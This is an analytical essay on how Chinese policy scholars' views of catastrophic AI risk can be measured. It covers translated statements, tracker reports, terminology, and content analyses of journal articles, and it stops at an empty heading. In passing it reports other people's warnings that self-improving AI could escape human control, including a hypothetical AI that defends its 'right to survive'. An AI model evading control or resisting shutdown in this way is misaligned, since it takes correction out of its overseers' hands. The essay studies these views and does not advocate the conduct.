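# Evidence on how Chinese policy scholars' views of catastrophic AI risk are distributed

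## What is being measured, and in whom

Chinese policy scholars are researchers at China's universities, academies and think tanks who study the law, governance, security and international politics of artificial intelligence (AI). Like specialists elsewhere, they disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm, whether from misuse, such as a terrorist group using AI to design a pathogen, or from loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Existential risk, the chance that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, is the extreme case.

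Nobody appears to have published a census of what these scholars believe, so analysts infer it from translated statements, journal articles, a few surveys, signed declarations and accounts of closed meetings. They study these views because the scholars have some influence. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) observes that academics tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, whereas technology executives often dominate the debate in the United States. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, makes the slightly more cautious claim that expert views do not reflect official policy but help shape the domestic debate.

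### Who counts as a policy scholar

A few institutions employ many of the relevant scholars. Tsinghua University in Beijing has the Institute for AI International Governance and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). CISS has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019, according to its *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). These are Track 2 dialogues, meetings of non-officials from different countries. Fudan University in Shanghai has its Development Institute, where Jiang Tianjiao writes on AI and nuclear stability. At the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), Zhou Hui works on AI law and Zhao Hai on international politics. Others work at think tanks close to government, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology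 (CAICT), which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which covers foreign affairs and security.

The list is not exhaustive. Any sensible definition of a policy scholar would also include Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University who writes on AI and biological weapons, and Li Qiang, who directs a military law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law and writes on how to define AI risks. CAICT is harder to classify because it also tests AI models. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes CAICT's "Fangsheng" platform, which checks outputs for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". Some of CAICT's staff are closer to engineers than to policy scholars.

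Foreign readers more often encounter the views of AI scientists than those of policy scholars. Sheehan dates the early spread of concern in China from around 2020, and the people he quotes on it include Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), and Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) also begin their account with a small group of scientists, but in the late 2010s. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* is based on the views of three AI scientists, Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo.

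AI scientists' opinions are poor evidence of what policy scholars think. A scientist can argue from experience of building systems, while a lawyer or a specialist in international relations mostly has to rely on others for technical claims. Zhou Hui does this openly, citing leading AI scientists when he writes that superintelligent systems might threaten human survival. If ten legal scholars cite the same few scientists, they have not made ten independent judgements about the technology, although each has decided that the warning is worth repeating.

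Some people are hard to classify. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of technology policy, co-wrote a 2023 paper about extreme AI risks with Yao and the foreign AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Carnegie researchers name Xue, Yao and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, as the key figures behind the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Of the three, only Xue is a policy scholar under a strict definition, though a looser one might include Fu.

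### Five questions inside one opinion

A "view on catastrophic AI risk" bundles together at least five answers:

1. Is the scenario possible?
2. How likely is it?
3. When could it come?
4. How does it rank against other risks?
5. What should be done about it?

Someone can say yes to the first question and still rank the risk low, as a CAICT report of November 2025 did. The report sorted AI risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind it. According to AI Safety in China, it rated loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with human-level ability across most intellectual tasks) as very severe but unlikely in the near term, with the technology still immature. It therefore gave this risk "medium-low priority", while saying that it warranted long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Data leaks from chatbots ranked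 higher, at medium priority, because they happen readily with existing technology, though they do much less harm. An analyst would therefore count CAICT as worried after asking only the first question, but as unconcerned after asking only the fourth.

How likely scholars think a risk is does not by itself determine how highly they rank it. *China's Perception of Existential Risk* (Gittings, 2024), a research note from the SOAS China Institute in London, quotes a principle from a 2015 climate report to which Tsinghua University contributed, that a very low probability may still mean a very high risk if the impact is catastrophic. Suppose two scholars agree that some AI disaster has a one in 1,000 chance of happening and would kill a billion people, which gives an expected toll of a million deaths. A scholar who ranks risks by expected toll would put this one above most present-day harms. A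 scholar who gives lower priority to risks that are unlikely in the near term, as CAICT does, would put it below chatbot leaks. A survey that asked only about likelihood would miss their disagreement about how to set priorities.

Many texts answer only some of the five. Zhou Hui's essay on AI legislation, which the same newsletter summarises, treats existential risk from superintelligence as possible and proposes giving the State Council, China's cabinet, the legal power to suspend particular high-risk technologies under strict conditions. The summary gives no probability or date, and extreme risk is not the essay's main subject. Proposing such a drastic remedy does not imply that Zhou thinks the danger is close, since people take precautions against disasters they do not expect.

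The first question also needs to name a scenario. Xiao Xi worries that AI models stripped of their safeguards could lower the technical barriers to bioterrorism. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a Chinese journal article on US military AI and strategic stability, argue that American use of AI in weapons raises the danger of nuclear war between the two countries. Part of their remedy is for China to strengthen its own AI-enabled forces, which few readers would expect from the phrase "concerned about catastrophic AI risk". Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a CISS report, examine the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal networks. All these authors treat a catastrophe or something close to it as possible, but they could do so without believing that an AI system will escape human control.

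Dong Ting, an associate research fellow at CISS, fits the questions least well. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, argues that countries and companies promote the definitions of AI risk that suit them, and that nobody can settle whether the greatest danger is mass unemployment, algorithmic discrimination or "superintelligent takeover". Dong adds that calling a risk constructed does not mean denying that it is real. Coding this as a no on possibility would be wrong, and a yes would be a stretch. Dong rejects an agreed ranking and gives no estimate on the remaining questions.

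### Range, shares and the denominator

The range of opinion is the set of views that exist among the scholars, and the shares are the fractions of scholars who hold each view. It takes fairly little evidence to show that a view exists. Zhou's essay is enough to establish that at least one senior legal scholar in China argues publicly for a power to halt AI on grounds of existential risk. It is harder to show that a view is absent, since an analyst may not have found it.

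Estimating what share of scholars hold a view requires knowing the total number of scholars. Suppose an analyst finds 30 scholars who have warned of loss of control and 20 who have dismissed it. If China has 100 policy scholars who write on AI, between 30% and 80% share the worry, depending on what the other 50 think. If it has 1,000, the range is 3% to 98%. In general, with *w* warnings, *d* dismissals and *N* scholars, the share who are worried lies between *w*/*N* and (*N* − *d*)/*N*. Even these bounds assume that scholars believe what they publish, which is not a safe assumption where the state limits public speech.

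Collecting more statements narrows the bounds only slowly. If 30 of 50 collected statements express worry, that 60% describes the collection, not the share of scholars who are worried. A newsletter about AI safety selects writers who discuss AI safety, and a scholar who thinks the subject is a distraction may never write about it. Estimating the share of scholars would require listing the population first, then either asking everyone or sampling at random. Listing the population means deciding who counts, and including all of CAICT's engineers could give a different answer from including only professors of law and international relations.

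### *Anquan*, and the words for losing control

Chinese uses one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both "safety" and "security". In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), a proposal addressed to Chinese engineers, Zhao (2026) distinguishes safety, which is about a system harming its surroundings, from security, which is about threats in the surroundings harming the system. An engineer writing that security problems affect a machine's safety case ends up with 安全影响安全论证, "*anquan* affects the *anquan* case". Zhao recommends 安保 (*anbao*) for security, but would keep the official names of Chinese laws and technical standards, which already use *anquan* for both.

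Translating 安全 as "security" or "safety" can change the meaning of a slogan that Sheehan finds common among Chinese scholars and policy advisers, 不发展是最大的不安全. Sheehan translates it as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", which is a claim about national strength and falling behind the United States. It could also be translated as "failing to develop is the greatest safety risk", which sounds like a claim that slow progress is more dangerous than AI itself. A careless coder could record that version as an answer to the fourth question, but scholars who repeat the slogan may hold any view about loss of control.

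Context sometimes shows which sense of *anquan* is meant. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system of oversight for AI *anquan*, which the official translators rendered as "safety". Sheehan agrees with them because the clause appears in a passage on public safety, after disaster relief, food and drugs, and biosafety, while the Party raises its concerns about AI-generated content elsewhere. He still finds it unclear which dangers the leaders had in mind.

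The word *anquan* also has a political sense. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (Alex Colville, 2025) examines standards that China's internet regulator issued in the name of AI *anquan*. The standards list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Colville warns foreign analysts not to assume that shared vocabulary means agreement about catastrophic risk. His evidence concerns regulators and companies, so it does not show what any scholar thinks, but it does show that 人工智能安全 ("AI *anquan*") does not always refer to catastrophic risk.

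Translators also differ in whether they use "safety" or "security". DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a think tank's white paper has "AI security" in the title. Jeffrey Ding, in his newsletter ChinAI, translates the title of a 2025 CAICT report with "Safety/Security". The English text of *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, from China's cybersecurity standards committee TC260, uses "safety" in the title and "security" in the first principle. Anyone who searches English translations for "AI safety" will therefore miss some documents and find others only because of their wording.

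失控 (*shikong*), "loss of control", is an imprecise term. Li Qiang, who wrote the entry for Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. He proposed that it means an AI system fails to operate according to human objectives, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The first half of this definition would cover many ordinary malfunctions. Li also records the term being used for loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which extremists might extract from a model. A keyword count of 失控 would therefore mix concerns about human misuse with warnings about AI escaping human control.

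Chinese authors can express the idea of existential risk without using its standard translation, 生存风险 (*shengcun fengxian*). The second version of the *anquan* framework, for example, refers to uncontrolled risks that threaten "the survival and development of humanity". Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysts treat that version as a statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk. The English term is also imprecise. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), compiled by American experts, counts as existential an event that permanently harms at least 20% of the world's population, or immediately makes half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. A very large nuclear war could meet that definition and leave most of humanity alive. The two sides of the CISS–Brookings dialogue thought the problem serious enough to work on parallel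 glossaries. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that they put forward 20 AI risk terms at their February 2025 meeting and exchanged definitions of nine.

### How little direct study there is

Few researchers have asked directly about Chinese scholars' views of catastrophic AI risk. Gittings came close with his project on how China perceives existential risk, which covers nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics. He left AI out "for the time being" because he did not consider it a threat on the same level, except where its misapplication might trigger a nuclear war. He was also asking about government policy more than scholars' opinions. He had not yet identified a Chinese research body that covered the whole field of existential risk, as the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk does, so there was no obvious community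 of specialists to poll.

Concordia AI found a similar gap when it first tried to map AI safety work in China. *New report on the state of AI safety in China* describes a "significant lack of data" on what the Chinese public thinks of frontier AI, and dismisses most existing surveys as outdated, small and loosely worded. Concordia AI knew of no earlier report that had attempted a comprehensive map. Most of what has appeared since consists of statements that analysts collected to follow policy or to look for signs of common ground with other countries.

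## Translated and tracked statements by Chinese experts

Most foreign readers learn what Chinese experts think about AI risk from statements that other people have selected and then translated or summarised. These collections are purposive, meaning that people choose the statements for their relevance or influence. This is the right method for some purposes. A diplomat preparing for talks with Beijing, for example, needs to know what the State Council's advisers have written and would get little help from a random sample of law lecturers. But such a collection does not show what share of experts holds each view, and narrow selection criteria can also hide part of the range of views.

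### A search for people who acknowledge extreme risk

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, compared how experts in the two countries describe the dangers of advanced AI. Akash Wasil was at Georgetown University in Washington, and Tim Durgin, an independent researcher, is fluent in Chinese. They built the Chinese half of their collection in five steps:

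1. They started from a single term, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), artificial general intelligence.
2. Searching for it gave them further terms, among them 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (*duiqi*, "alignment", which means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend).
3. They searched in Simplified Chinese only, because they wanted opinion from the mainland.
4. They kept statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security. They gave priority to senior faculty at top universities, staff at leading AI companies, officials, and people likely to advise officials.
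5. They used an English translation where one existed, and Durgin translated the rest.

Starting the search from the keyword "AGI" favours people who write about the technology itself. An international relations scholar who fears that military AI makes nuclear war more likely can write a whole article without the term. The inclusion rule in step 4 matters more, because it would discard an article by a sceptic who calls AGI a distant fantasy, even though the search would find it. Wasil and Durgin acknowledge that they did not aim to characterise debates about how likely or plausible the risks are.

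Their Chinese list has twelve quotations. Seven come from official documents: four from the government's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and three from TC260's security requirements for generative AI. One TC260 passage requires providers to suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" content three times in a row or five times in a day, which has little to do with extreme risk. Another quotation comes from a paper by Peking University computer scientists whom the list does not name.

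That leaves four named people. Zhang Ya-Qin directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, Fang Binxing runs a national engineering laboratory for network security at Guangzhou University, and Zhang Bo is a professor of computer science at Tsinghua. Zeng Yi comes closest to a policy scholar because he directs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but he too is a scientist by background. The list includes no lawyers or specialists in international relations. In his quoted statement, Zhang Bo calls for people from law and ethics to take part in governing AI.

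The American half instead features two groups of senators, a congressman and two AI experts testifying to the Senate. Some of the contrast between the two countries is therefore between scientists and politicians.

### An "influential minority" of what?

Wasil and Durgin write that "some influential minority of Chinese scholars" have expressed concern about existential risk. They estimate neither how many scholars are worried nor how many there are in total, and their list cannot be used to estimate either number because it includes only statements that acknowledge serious risk. It would look much the same if 5% of Chinese scholars were worried or if 95% were. The word "influential" also partly reflects their method, since they gave priority to senior and well-connected speakers.

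Wasil and Durgin may still be right. Someone who reads Chinese and has spent weeks searching will form an impression of how often the worry comes up, and "minority" is a plausible one. But they call their method subjective and say they did not examine trends statistically, so readers who repeat the phrase as a finding give it too much weight.

The quotations also say less about likelihood than they seem to. The Peking University paper warns that *if* an "intelligence explosion" occurs, meaning that AI rapidly improves itself, the default result will be catastrophic. Fang writes that *if* AI systems evolve to the point of defending a "right to survive", disaster will follow. The chance of catastrophe by this route is the chance that the condition comes true multiplied by the chance of catastrophe once it has:

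P(explosion and catastrophe) = P(explosion) × P(catastrophe | explosion)

An author could put the first factor at one in 10,000 and the second at 0.99, and their product would be about one in 10,000. Both quotations show that somebody considers the outcome possible and very bad, but neither includes an estimate of its probability.

A quotation can also misrepresent its source's quality. The Peking University paper appears to be a 2021 article on the security risks of AGI by Huang Tiejun and six co-authors, which Logogram examines at length and finds meandering and in places confused. In one passage "consciousness" seems to mean whatever lets people learn from few examples, and in another it is a quality that leads a system to evade control. The paper proposes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, then calls it extremely difficult to recreate the human value system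 with them. The one translated sentence is a firm warning that shows none of these problems.

A single statement also doesn't establish a person's overall view. Logogram follows Huang over ten years. In 2015 he hoped that a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity, but conceded that it might turn out to be a devil. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In a 2025 interview he preferred building stronger shields to blunting the spear, but did not renounce the pause. An accurate translation of any one of these statements would give readers a different impression of his views. Wasil and Durgin quote Zhang Bo only on cooperation, but in 2022 he said that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant a more ordinary problem, the unreliability of neural networks, so summarizing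 him as "worried about loss of control" would be misleading. He dismissed the danger that people would misuse AI to make weapons.

Wasil and Durgin cite all four named quotations to Chinese Perspectives on AI, a website of translations run by Concordia AI. Because they drew on that website, the appearance of the same scientists in both collections is not corroboration.

This overlap also rules out estimating the number of worried experts by comparing two lists of them. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population, catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If the first catch has *a* animals, the second has *b*, and *m* are in both, the population is about *a* × *b* / *m*. By the same formula, lists of 20 and 30 experts with 10 names in common would suggest a total of 60. But the method assumes that being on one list does not make a person more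 likely to be on the other. An analyst who compiles one list from the other inflates *m* and gets too small an estimate. Even a good estimate would cover only experts who have voiced the worry in public.

### Concordia AI's reports

Concordia AI keeps the longest-running record of Chinese work on AI safety. It published the first *State of AI Safety in China* in October 2023 and has issued further editions since. The Spring 2024 edition (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) has 107 slides on technical research, regulation, companies, expert views and public opinion.

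The edition's rules for technical research are explicit enough for others to repeat the exercise. Zhou, Ng and Tse collected papers on frontier models with a substantial Chinese contribution from April 2023 to May 2024, and treated each paper's last two or three authors as the people who probably guided it. They counted a research group as "key" if at least one member held that position on three or more papers, a threshold others could dispute. They found 11 key groups and nearly 15 papers a month over the latest six months, up from six a month in the seven months before.

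The report gives no comparable rule for expert views. The chapter covers developments since the previous edition, so it favours what is new. It would have had nothing new to report about a scholar who repeated a warning from 2022 or who still thought the danger remote.

The chapter's main finding is that "a small but influential group of Chinese experts", in dialogue with foreign scholars, agreed on red lines that AI must not cross. The dialogues were the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), so there is a list of signatories for this group, but Zhou, Ng and Tse give no comparison to support "small". They also found growing support for minimum spending on AI safety, an idea previously almost absent from Chinese discussion. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, gave figures of 10% to 20% of a company's staff or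 funding. A few advisers had also begun to write about AI and biological security. They included Zhang Weiwen, who directs a biosafety research centre at Tianjin University, and a researcher at the Development Research Center, a think tank under the State Council.

Experts' earlier warnings had mostly come at AI conferences, but some later reached party and political audiences. In late 2023, Gao Wen, who had briefed Xi Jinping and other leaders on AI in 2018, wrote two articles for newspapers under the Central Party School and the Communist Party's Publicity Department. Zhou, Ng and Tse report that in these articles he noted the risk of AGI leading to the "extinction of humanity" and called for AI to be safe, controllable and aligned. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, raised AGI risks in a speech to delegates of the Chinese People's Political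 Consultative Conference, the top national political advisory body.

Gao's articles are good evidence that someone with access to the leadership could write about human extinction for party readers, but not that other experts agreed with him or that the readers were persuaded. Zhu's speech is harder to classify. He proposed addressing loss of control by giving the machine a value system, or "heart", so that it shares human norms. But he also spoke about routes to AGI and China's competitive advantages, so someone tracking the technology race could quote the speech as evidence of Chinese ambition.

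The chapter names eleven Chinese experts, but only Xue Lan of Tsinghua is clearly a policy scholar. Zhang Weiwen may be another, and the unnamed researcher at the Development Research Center would also qualify. The rest are scientists, company executives and one former diplomat, Fu Ying. No entry records an expert who doubts the danger.

The edition covers legal scholars in its chapter on domestic governance, not in the one called "Expert Views". A team led from CASS drafted a model AI law, and Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, led a rival draft. Zhou, Ng and Tse found that both drafts mainly promote AI development but contain provisions relevant to frontier safety. Across the two drafts, these include special oversight of the largest models and a clause on aligning AGI with human values. Drafting a clause on AGI is some evidence of what a scholar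 wants done, even if the scholar never speaks publicly about extinction.

Zhou, Ng and Tse follow the British summit in focusing on the most capable models and dangerous specialised ones, and they leave out lethal autonomous weapons to concentrate on non-military risks. This scope is reasonable for a report on AI safety, but it also largely excludes scholars who worry about a catastrophic nuclear war between China and the United States, such as Jiang Tianjiao at Fudan.

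Concordia AI's 2026 report counts papers, research groups and dialogues, but not opinions. Concordia AI released it on 14 July 2026 with an interactive companion website, according to the post list of its *AI Safety in China*. The report's best-publicised number this year is again a count of papers on frontier AI safety, which rose from about 36 in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

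Technical researchers wrote the papers, and their output depends on funding and jobs as well as conviction, so that growth doesn't show that policy scholars are more worried. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that technical safety research in China keeps growing while independent organisations have almost no funding, and that graduates who care about AI risk are still expected to get a "real" job. The same shortage could keep worried policy scholars writing about data protection or export controls, so the small number of published warnings may partly reflect a lack of jobs.

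### The newsletter

Concordia AI's newsletter covers the periods between editions. In May 2024 it came out every two weeks and had more than 700 subscribers from AI laboratories, governments, think tanks and the media. By early 2025 Concordia AI planned to publish it monthly, but *AI Safety in China #19* covered January to March in one long issue because staff had been busy with the AI summit in Paris and other projects. In September 2026 the newsletter published two numbered briefs and a long essay on open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Monthly counts of the warnings in its archive therefore reflect Concordia AI's workload as well as the Chinese debate.

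Items in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter often give some background, a summary of the content, and then Concordia AI's own interpretation under the heading "Implications". For instance, *AI Safety in China #23* suggested that APEC, the forum of Pacific economies, might become a venue for cooperation on AI governance, but noted that its discussions had so far leaned towards development. This separation lets readers use the summary without accepting the interpretation.

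The editors select material by subject. They covered the November 2025 CAICT report that gave loss of control a fairly low priority, and listed the low ranking among the issue's key takeaways. Wasil and Durgin's rule might also have included the report as an acknowledgement of the risk, but the quotation could easily have omitted the ranking.

Much of the newsletter's material comes from events. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that self-improving AI systems could escape control. Concordia AI's staff attended the opening ceremony in person, which gave them access that a reader in Washington lacks, but conference speakers are as self-selected as the newsletter's other sources.

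### A tracker that takes part

Concordia AI takes part in the Chinese debate that it tracks. Zhou, Ng and Tse state in a slide on conflicts of interest that the organisation is independent and takes no money from any government or political group. It has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, but says none of these fees were related to the report. It also hosts forums, organises lectures and advises on policy inside China. In June 2023 it co-hosted a full-day forum on AI safety at the Beijing Academy of AI's annual conference, and it holds the post of deputy chief expert on the safety governance committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee. More recently, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, it has partnered with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory on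 work on frontier risks.

These ties could bias the record. Concordia AI wants China to take AI safety seriously, so it has a motive to notice people who already do, and it has to keep working with the experts and institutions it describes. Some of the statements may also exist because Concordia AI invited the speaker.

Its published judgements are not especially flattering, though. The Spring 2024 edition found no apparent focus on frontier safety among China's top leaders and described companies' internal ethics work as largely a black box. In May 2026 the newsletter ran a headline saying that safety against loss of control was stagnating in frontier models. There is no sign of invented or inflated concern. The likely bias is in whom it covers, and readers can partly correct for that by checking who is missing.

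### Who picks the translations

Several other projects translate Chinese texts into English. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, runs Interpret: China, which publishes translations with commentary by analysts. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, writes the newsletter ChinAI, which he describes in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* as translations of Chinese-language "musings" on AI and related topics. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, readers picked that issue's text from the previous week's selection. Sinification covers debates in the Chinese establishment. Its editors also prepare a monthly digest for the newsletter Sinocism, and they explain in the July 2026 edition, *Advantage Does Not Equal Victory* (2026), that AI helped draft the summaries but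 did not choose the material.

| Project | Who selects | Rule, so far as stated | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret: China | CSIS | None given with its set on AI risk | People who follow US–China competition |
| ChinAI | Ding makes a shortlist, readers choose | What interests Ding and then his readers | Subscribers interested in Chinese AI |
| Sinification | Its editors | Debate within the Chinese establishment | China-watchers, including Sinocism's subscribers |
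| Logogram | One essayist | Scientists vocal on safety whom Western media had covered less | English readers who know the AI safety debate |
| Chinese Perspectives on AI | Concordia AI | Expert views on AI | English readers |

Sinification's selection rule looks the most promising for policy scholars. "AI & Tech" is one of nine headings in its July digest, alongside the Middle East and the South China Sea, so a scholar can be included without having said anything about safety. Logogram's rule is the most explicit, restricting the essay to scientists who speak up. ChinAI filters texts twice, first through Ding's own selection and then through a vote of his readers, but the losing candidates are listed in the previous issue.

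Newer trackers are unlikely to fill the gap. The China AI Bulletin monitors government filings, standards, laboratory releases and industry news, but does not list academic journals among its sources. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *AI Under Heaven—01* introduces a newsletter on how AI serves China's domestic and international strategies. Its writer previously followed state media closely at China Media Project.

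Logogram also suggests that some Chinese experts may comment on AI safety to place themselves in a global class of visionaries. It considers this more likely the more recent and limited their engagement is. It rejects the stronger suspicion that the statements are meant to deceive foreigners, because most of its sources are in Chinese, on local platforms, and many are speeches to Chinese audiences. That is a sensible test, and a collector could apply it to each statement by recording the audience and how long the speaker has worked on AI safety.

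### Two collections from the spring of 2024

In April 2024 CSIS published four translated texts under the heading "AI risks and mitigation", with commentaries by Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies and Rogier Creemers of Leiden University. Scholars wrote only one of the four, an article on ChatGPT and national security by Huang Rihan, a journalism professor, and Yao Haolong, a master's student in international relations. The others are a CAICT white paper on AI-generated content, remarks by a vice minister of science, and the readout of a State Council meeting about rural revitalisation.

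In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Arcesati and Creemers (2024) report that Huang and Yao fear the United States will use its lead in AI to preserve its hegemony, and that generative AI will divide the world into "haves and have-nots". Huang and Yao also expect Western countries to manipulate public opinion, and they mention leaks of sensitive data, unforeseen military uses, a lower threshold for crime, and mass unemployment. They want China to build regional organisations that share training data and models with other countries.

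Arcesati concludes that control of online information and network security is the top concern in the CAICT paper, and that China will probably try to shape AI development and standards in poorer countries. Creemers concludes from the four texts that managing risk comes first, particularly where politically undesirable content or national security is at stake. Creemers also concludes that AI is critical to China's new growth model, and that pursuing it will sharpen competition with the West. Neither commentator mentions loss of control or extinction.

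Zhou, Ng and Tse published their Spring 2024 edition six weeks later, and it included Gao Wen's warning about extinction. Both accounts can be accurate. The texts CSIS chose led its commentators to describe a state preoccupied with content, growth and American power, while Concordia AI looked for frontier risk and found people who discuss it. Together they show that both outlooks existed in China in 2024, but not which was more common among scholars. Only one of the CSIS texts came from scholars, so the CSIS selection is weak evidence of their views.

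### An essay that does not fit

Dong Ting's essay on AI's greatest risk, which CISS posted in September 2025, is a useful test of these rules because Dong is clearly a policy scholar writing about catastrophe. Dong begins with Geoffrey Hinton telling the 2025 World AI Conference that AI might soon surpass humanity and threaten its survival, after which scientists and officials nodded and their countries went back to competing. Dong asks why survival can't unite humanity if the threat is truly existential.

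Dong argues that countries and companies compete to define AI risk because it cannot be measured like a bomb's blast yield and fallout, and lacks the increasingly solid scientific consensus that exists on climate change. American talk of existential risk from "frontier models" makes Silicon Valley's companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europeans stress ethics, where they can extend their experience of regulating data, and companies and professions also favour dangers they are equipped to handle. Dong treats China the same way, describing its slogan that AI safety is a "global public good" as a narrative that challenges Western dominance. Dong recommends letting different systems of governance compete and learn from each other, arguing that a single agreed framework is neither achievable nor necessary.

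Dong's essay appeared after Wasil and Durgin had finished collecting statements. Under their rule it would be a marginal case at best, since it discusses claims of extreme risk without endorsing or denying them. Careless quotation could misrepresent it in either direction. The opening paragraph has a sentence about AI threatening our survival, but that is Hinton's view. Near the end, Dong hopes that the public will not be "paralyzed by doomsday prophecies", which could make him look like a sceptic if quoted without the rest of the sentence, which warns equally against technological utopias. The essay also appeared first in English, in China Daily, so a project that only translates from Chinese would have no reason to include it.

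Dong's argument also applies to the people who collect these statements. A report that takes its scope from the British summit's idea of frontier risk adopts one party's definition before looking for Chinese opinion, which on Dong's account is a political choice. This criticism has limits, since any search needs a scope and Zhou, Ng and Tse state theirs on an early slide. But it explains how a search for "views on AI safety", even one made in good faith, could miss scholars who object to the category.

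A year after the essay, the objection had become prominent in Chinese official commentary. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI development. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) recounts that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". China Daily, which had published Dong, called the proposal a self-serving bid for profit. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report by Lily Kuo reprinted in The Straits Times, describes doomsday warnings as feeling remote and Western to many in China.

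None of this is direct evidence of scholars' views, and foreign analysts disagree even about what it shows of the government's position. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. A scholar who held that position would agree that a catastrophe is possible but oppose slowing down. A collection of statements acknowledging the risk would include that scholar alongside Gao Wen without showing that the two might disagree about what to do.

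## Content analyses of journal articles and news media

In a content analysis, the researcher decides in advance which texts to include and how to classify them, then reads them all and counts how many fall into each category. This avoids one weakness of the translated collections, because a sceptical article is as likely to be counted as a worried one. The quality of the result depends on how well the texts represent the people being studied and how well the categories capture their opinions. Most content analyses of Chinese writing on AI were about ethics or military modernisation, so their categories are poorly suited to measuring views of catastrophic risk.

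### From a search to a count

Junhua Zhu of the University of Turku in Finland reviewed Chinese academic writing on AI ethics in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (2022). Zhu searched China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the main database of Chinese journal articles, for 人工智能伦理 ("AI ethics"), and accepted only articles published from 2011 to 2020 in journals on the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index, a list of the more influential journals. The search returned 328 articles. Zhu discarded 55 after checking titles, abstracts and keywords, and another 11 after a full reading, which left 262. Zhu then read these line by line, marked each passage that named an ethical issue or proposed a remedy, and grouped the passages into categories.

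Ideally, a second person codes the same articles without seeing the first person's answers, to check whether both understand the categories the same way, but Zhu does not mention a second coder.

Privacy came up in the most articles (99 of 262), followed by equality (95) and a category that Zhu calls agency (88). Security came up in 50. No category covered catastrophic or existential risk. The closest topic, what would happen if an AI "singularity" arrived, fell under agency, along with whether someone can marry an AI and whether AGI should count as a moral agent. At most 88 articles, about a third, raised any of these questions, and the number that discussed the singularity could be much smaller.

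The security category included other worries about catastrophe. Nearly half of the security passages concerned national security, which covered the fear that AI would escalate an arms race and set off wars, but also deepfake propaganda by terrorists or hostile powers.

The count for agency also combines opposite opinions. Some authors defended a human-centred ethics against the prospect of very capable AI. Others, such as Song Bing, argued that Confucianism, Buddhism and Taoism have never put humans at the centre, which makes Chinese people less suspicious and fearful of AI as a moral agent. An article would add to the count whether it shared this fear or treated it as a Western habit.

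Of the 328 articles in the search results, 289 came from 2020 and only three from before 2019, so Zhu's "decade" of articles comes mostly from one year, two years before ChatGPT was released. Authors cited AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, more often than any other case (28 times). They referred to Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics 37 times and to the Chinese government's 2019 principles for responsible AI 21 times. Their views may have changed since then.

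### Agreeing on a rare category

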